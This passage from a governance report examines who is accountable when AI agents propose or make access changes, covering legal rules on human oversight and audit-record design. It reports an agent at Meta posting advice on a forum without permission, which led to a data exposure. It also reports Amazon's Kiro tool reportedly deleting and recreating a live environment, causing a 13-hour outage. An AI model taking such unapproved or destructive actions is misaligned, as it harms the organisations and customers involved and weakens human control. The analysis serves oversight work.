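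Clayton is probably right that the engineer could have prevented the exposure. Whoever let the agent post on the forum without permission could also have prevented it, as could a rule requiring a second person to check any change that opens access to sensitive data. Meta's statement names only one of these causes, the one furthest from the company's own choices about the agent.

Bad advice does the same damage whether it comes from a person or an AI, so comparing the agent to a human adviser is fair when the question is what caused the harm. The comparison works less well when someone has to explain the advice. A colleague who posts an answer can say how sure they are, and will probably have to explain themselves if it goes wrong. The agent's answer appeared without the engineer who ran it first reading it and choosing to share it, so nobody at Meta had vouched for the advice. Readers can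 see from a label that a machine wrote the post, but they still have nobody to ask about it.

In the terms used here, the agent only made a suggestion. It needed no permission to change access, because a person with that permission did what it recommended. An organisation that restricts its agents' permissions could still have the same accident unless somebody also checks the changes people make on an agent's advice.

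### Amazon's Kiro tool

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused an AWS interruption in December 2025. Both say engineers were using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The tool had permission to act.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes, it chose to delete and recreate its working environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, though such changes normally require it.

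Amazon blames the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says a role had the wrong settings, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It also says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon told CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, 2026) that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

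Amazon's explanation leaves open who is accountable. If the role was too broad, someone defined or approved it, and that person may not be the engineer who ran Kiro. "User error" covers either person's mistake. The new peer review also suggests that Amazon saw a weakness in its process as well as in one engineer's work, although a company may sensibly add a safeguard after an accident without accepting that the lack of one caused it.

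Executives may have played a part too. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and tracked adoption closely. This doesn't prove that the engineers felt pressure to let it work alone, but an executive who sets a target for AI use should have to explain what was done to keep that use safe, just as the engineer has to explain the command.

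Later outages led to a similar argument. Nolan reports that in March 2026 internal Amazon documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't its cause. Without a record of who deleted the reference and why, outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or concealed AI's role.

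Agents shared across a company make it harder to find the responsible person. In an article contributed to The Hacker News, the security company Wing Security argues that such agents often have broad permissions but no clear owner or approver. Wing sells products for this problem and gives no figures, so the article is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But the insurer can address it with little effort by naming one person for each agent who is responsible for its purpose and permissions. If that person leaves, the insurer can switch the agent off until somebody else takes over.

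### Does the approver simply absorb the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, lost control. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on a design that had left them with so little practice at manual flying.

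Ben Green makes a related criticism of legislation in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. In his view, the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to front-line staff.

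The insurer's security manager could easily end up in this position. She didn't choose the AI system, can't inspect the model and may have only a few minutes for each proposal. The catch rates in the previous section suggest that many people in her place would miss a rare mistake. If the board dismissed her over the role rule, that wouldn't change the workload, the drafting or the missing test on a southern claim, so the next manager would probably make the same mistake.

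One argument for naming an approver is that it makes someone ask questions. A manager who knows her name will go on the change has a reason to ask why the fraud team needs every claim. With a committee or an automatic process, everyone may assume that somebody else has asked. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found some support for this in *Accountability and automation bias*, an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Those who expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors of automation bias than those who didn't.

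That result depends on what people expect to have to justify. If the insurer held the security manager responsible for delays but not for the access she approves, it would encourage her to approve too readily. People doing a flying task also have instruments to check the aid against. If the manager has nothing to check the proposal against, knowing that she will have to explain her decision may only make her anxious.

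Both arguments can be right, because they concern different senses of accountability. The case for naming an approver is mainly about giving someone authority and making that person explain the decision, while the crumple-zone objection is mainly about penalising people who lacked control. The insurer can therefore ask the manager to explain every approval, but penalise her only for what she could have done differently, such as ignoring a counterexample on her screen. If the comparison never reached her, or she had 40 changes to approve that day, the person who designed the process should answer for that.

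Green would go further and put the burden of proof on the institution. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, before it adopts the algorithm. For the insurer, this would mean testing its reviewers with planted errors before relying on their approval, and having the executives sign off on the result. If reviewers catch one error in seven, the executives can't reasonably present the review as the main safeguard.

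### When a recommendation is legally a decision

The law places most duties on organisations, not on the employee who clicked "approve". Suppose the insurer also does business in the EU and the UK. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, responsible for keeping the data secure. Under Article 5(2), the controller must also be able to show that it complies. When the northern investigator reads her cousin's claim, the regulator will ask the insurer for an explanation and can fine the company, whatever the security manager did. A supplier that processes personal data for the insurer has its own duties, but hiring one doesn't relieve the insurer of the controller's duties.

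Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

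*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, makes it risky for an organisation to assume that it avoids Article 22 by having a person accept the AI's recommendation. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA about the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, claiming trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

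The court examined whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's scoring was automatic. As for the effect, the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. The judges concluded that calculating the score is itself the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

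They also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The lender might have to give an explanation but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The same gap would exist at the insurer if the AI supplier kept its scoring secret and the security manager could say only that the system had recommended a removal.

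The ruling doesn't make every access recommendation a regulated decision. An analyst who loses a permission she never used has suffered no significant effect. But if the insurer paid claims handlers a fee for each claim, a handler would lose her income if a manager closed her account because of the software's risk score. If managers nearly always followed the score, a court might treat it as the decision. Customers have an even stronger case if an access policy locks them out of the service they use to claim benefits.

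The comparison also needs care because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, and part of the court's reasoning depended on that. If the insurer runs its own model, it holds the information that the claims handler needs, so the gap is smaller. But the ruling has influenced thinking beyond credit scores. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023), Hamburg's data protection commissioner responded on the day of the judgment by comparing credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others.

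How often managers follow a score is only a rough guide to whether they draw strongly on it, since even a perfect reviewer would accept nearly every recommendation from an accurate system. To show that its managers decide for themselves, the insurer needs examples of the checks they made, the questions they asked and the recommendations they refused.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has replaced Article 22 in its own version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026.

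The new UK rules are more permissive than the EU's, which prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. The UK generally allows such decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The UK rules are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation then needs the person's explicit consent, unless it has both a contractual or legal basis for the decision and a substantial public interest in the processing. The insurer could trigger these rules without realising it if it gave its software sick-leave records so that employees who are ill keep their access. The records would make the software's findings more accurate, but they would also bring health data into any decision the software makes alone.

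What counts as meaningful human involvement still depends partly on guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published a draft of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) on 31 March. An ICO impact assessment (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement human involvement inconsistently. The government can also define by regulation which cases count as meaningful.

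According to advice for employers published by the legal directory Chambers, meeting the test in practice means that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A manager who may only confirm what the software chose would not meet the test. Neither would one who watches the software close accounts and can reopen them later, although that power could help to meet the duty to offer human intervention. Being on the loop is therefore probably not enough for meaningful involvement, and being in the loop is enough only if the person actually considers the case.

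### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system works, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

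These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

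Most internal access policies may fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, in fields such as education, employment, credit and policing. The list includes setting prices for health insurance, but not deciding which of the insurer's staff may open a claim. It also includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity, so access software is not automatically high-risk because its operator runs an important network.

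An access tool is most likely to fall under Annex III through the employment category, which includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour, or that informs decisions about promotion and dismissal. A tool that reports unused permissions probably falls outside this category, but one that scores employees as potential data thieves and sends the scores to the personnel department probably falls within it. The insurer could bring its existing tool into the category by using its access logs to assess how hard people work.

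The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on the classification, which may give organisations clearer answers on borderline cases. In the meantime, Article 26 is a useful standard even for systems it doesn't cover, because an approver with competence, training, authority and support is much less likely to become a crumple zone than one who has only an approve button.

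### What the board can't delegate

Two other EU laws put duties directly on senior management. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health care, along with some smaller ones. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee how it carries them out and have training. National law must also allow managers to be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on these measures. Article 21 lists access control policies among the required measures, so a large hospital's board must approve its approach to access rather than leave the subject entirely to security staff.

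Because NIS2 is a directive, each EU country writes its own version, and the penalties for individual managers vary. Insurers aren't on NIS2's list of sectors but come under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied directly to banks, most insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 of DORA makes the management body ultimately responsible for managing the firm's IT risks. Regulators can penalise members of that body for breaches, subject to national law.

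DORA also contains the most specific duties here on access policy. Article 9 requires firms to limit access to what approved functions need, which is a version of least privilege. They must also have a controlled process, approved by management, for recording, testing, assessing, approving and verifying all changes to their systems, including security settings. The article doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each change. An insurer could therefore argue that removing an expired permission automatically is lawful if its managers approved the procedure and the software records each removal. The argument would be much weaker for an AI system that writes new rules and applies them, since nobody would have approved what those rules allow.

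Under Article 28, a financial firm remains fully responsible for compliance when it uses outside technology services, so buying the system from a supplier doesn't transfer these duties. The insurer may recover money from the supplier under their contract, but it can't avoid responsibility to its regulator by blaming the model.

The board makes the decisions in the governance charter, including how many reviews staff can do properly, but neither law requires it to read Cedar. If the insurer gives the security manager more proposals than she can read, the board will find it hard to show that it oversaw the process, even if she signed each one carefully.

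### A record that shows who decided what

The insurer can answer none of the four questions from a log entry that reads "policy updated, approved". It needs a record that lets an auditor reconstruct the decision months later, when the model has changed and the people involved have forgotten the details. Here is what that record might hold for the insurer's final policy:

| Field | What to keep | At the insurer |
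|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The AI's exact draft, the instructions it received and the data it used | The draft that replaced the analysts' name with the fraud team's |
| Model version | The supplier, model, version and settings | The version in use that day, even if the supplier has since withdrawn it |
| Evidence shown | A copy of what was on the approver's screen | The list of who gains and loses access, and the replay of 48,000 requests |
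| Edits | Each change after the AI's draft, with its author | The engineer's new rule for the actuaries |
| Approver | Who approved what, with what authority, and how they proved their identity | The head of claims for the intent, the security manager for deployment |
| Reasons | The approver's own explanation, including doubts | "Actuaries need month-end access; head of claims agreed" |
| Policy version | Fingerprints of the old and new policies | The exact text that the deployment software accepted |
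| Expiry | When the approval lapses and when someone must review the policy | One week to deploy, one year to review |

The evidence has to be a copy, because a link to a dashboard will later show different figures. The copy protects the approver as well as the insurer. If the replay on the manager's screen left out the actuaries, she can prove she couldn't have known about them, but if it listed all 220 of their refused requests, she has to explain why she went ahead.

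Recording edits shows who contributed which part. Suppose the AI's draft contained the team condition and the engineer deleted it because it caused errors on older claims. An auditor who didn't have the draft would probably blame the model, but the insurer would learn from the draft that the problem was the missing team on those claims.

The manager should write the reasons herself, in a sentence or two, because a justification from the AI system may have had nothing to do with her decision. The insurer should also keep records of refusals, because they help show that its reviewers use their authority.

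Changes that software makes alone also need a record. The approver is whoever approved the standing rule, and the entry should identify that rule and its version. When software removes a contractor's access on Friday, the entry records the manager who set the end date as the approver. If no such person exists, the insurer has found an unauthorised change.

An AI product's built-in log may not be enough to identify who approved a decision. Microsoft's Conditional Access agent, which drafts sign-in policies, logs its actions under either the identity of the user who enabled it or, in new installations, its own identity. Suppose an administrator enabled an older installation under her own name, and a colleague later approved one of its suggestions. The log entry for the agent's action would have the administrator's name, not the colleague's. If the agent used its own identity, the entry would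 contain no person's name.

Removing the agent deletes its activity, suggestions and metrics, but the policies that came from those suggestions stay in force. An organisation that replaced the product could then have rules on its live systems and no record of why the agent proposed them. The organisation should export the suggestions as they arrive and have its deployment software write a separate entry for each approval.

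Someone other than the approver and the AI system's owner should control the record, for the same reason that NIST separates audit functions from access administration. Authors may add corrections but shouldn't be able to overwrite earlier entries. The record also needs its own access policy because it contains employees' names, their work patterns and perhaps notes on sick leave, and the copies of evidence may show customers' claims. The insurer could store claim numbers instead of medical details and limit access to auditors and the people investigating a particular decision.
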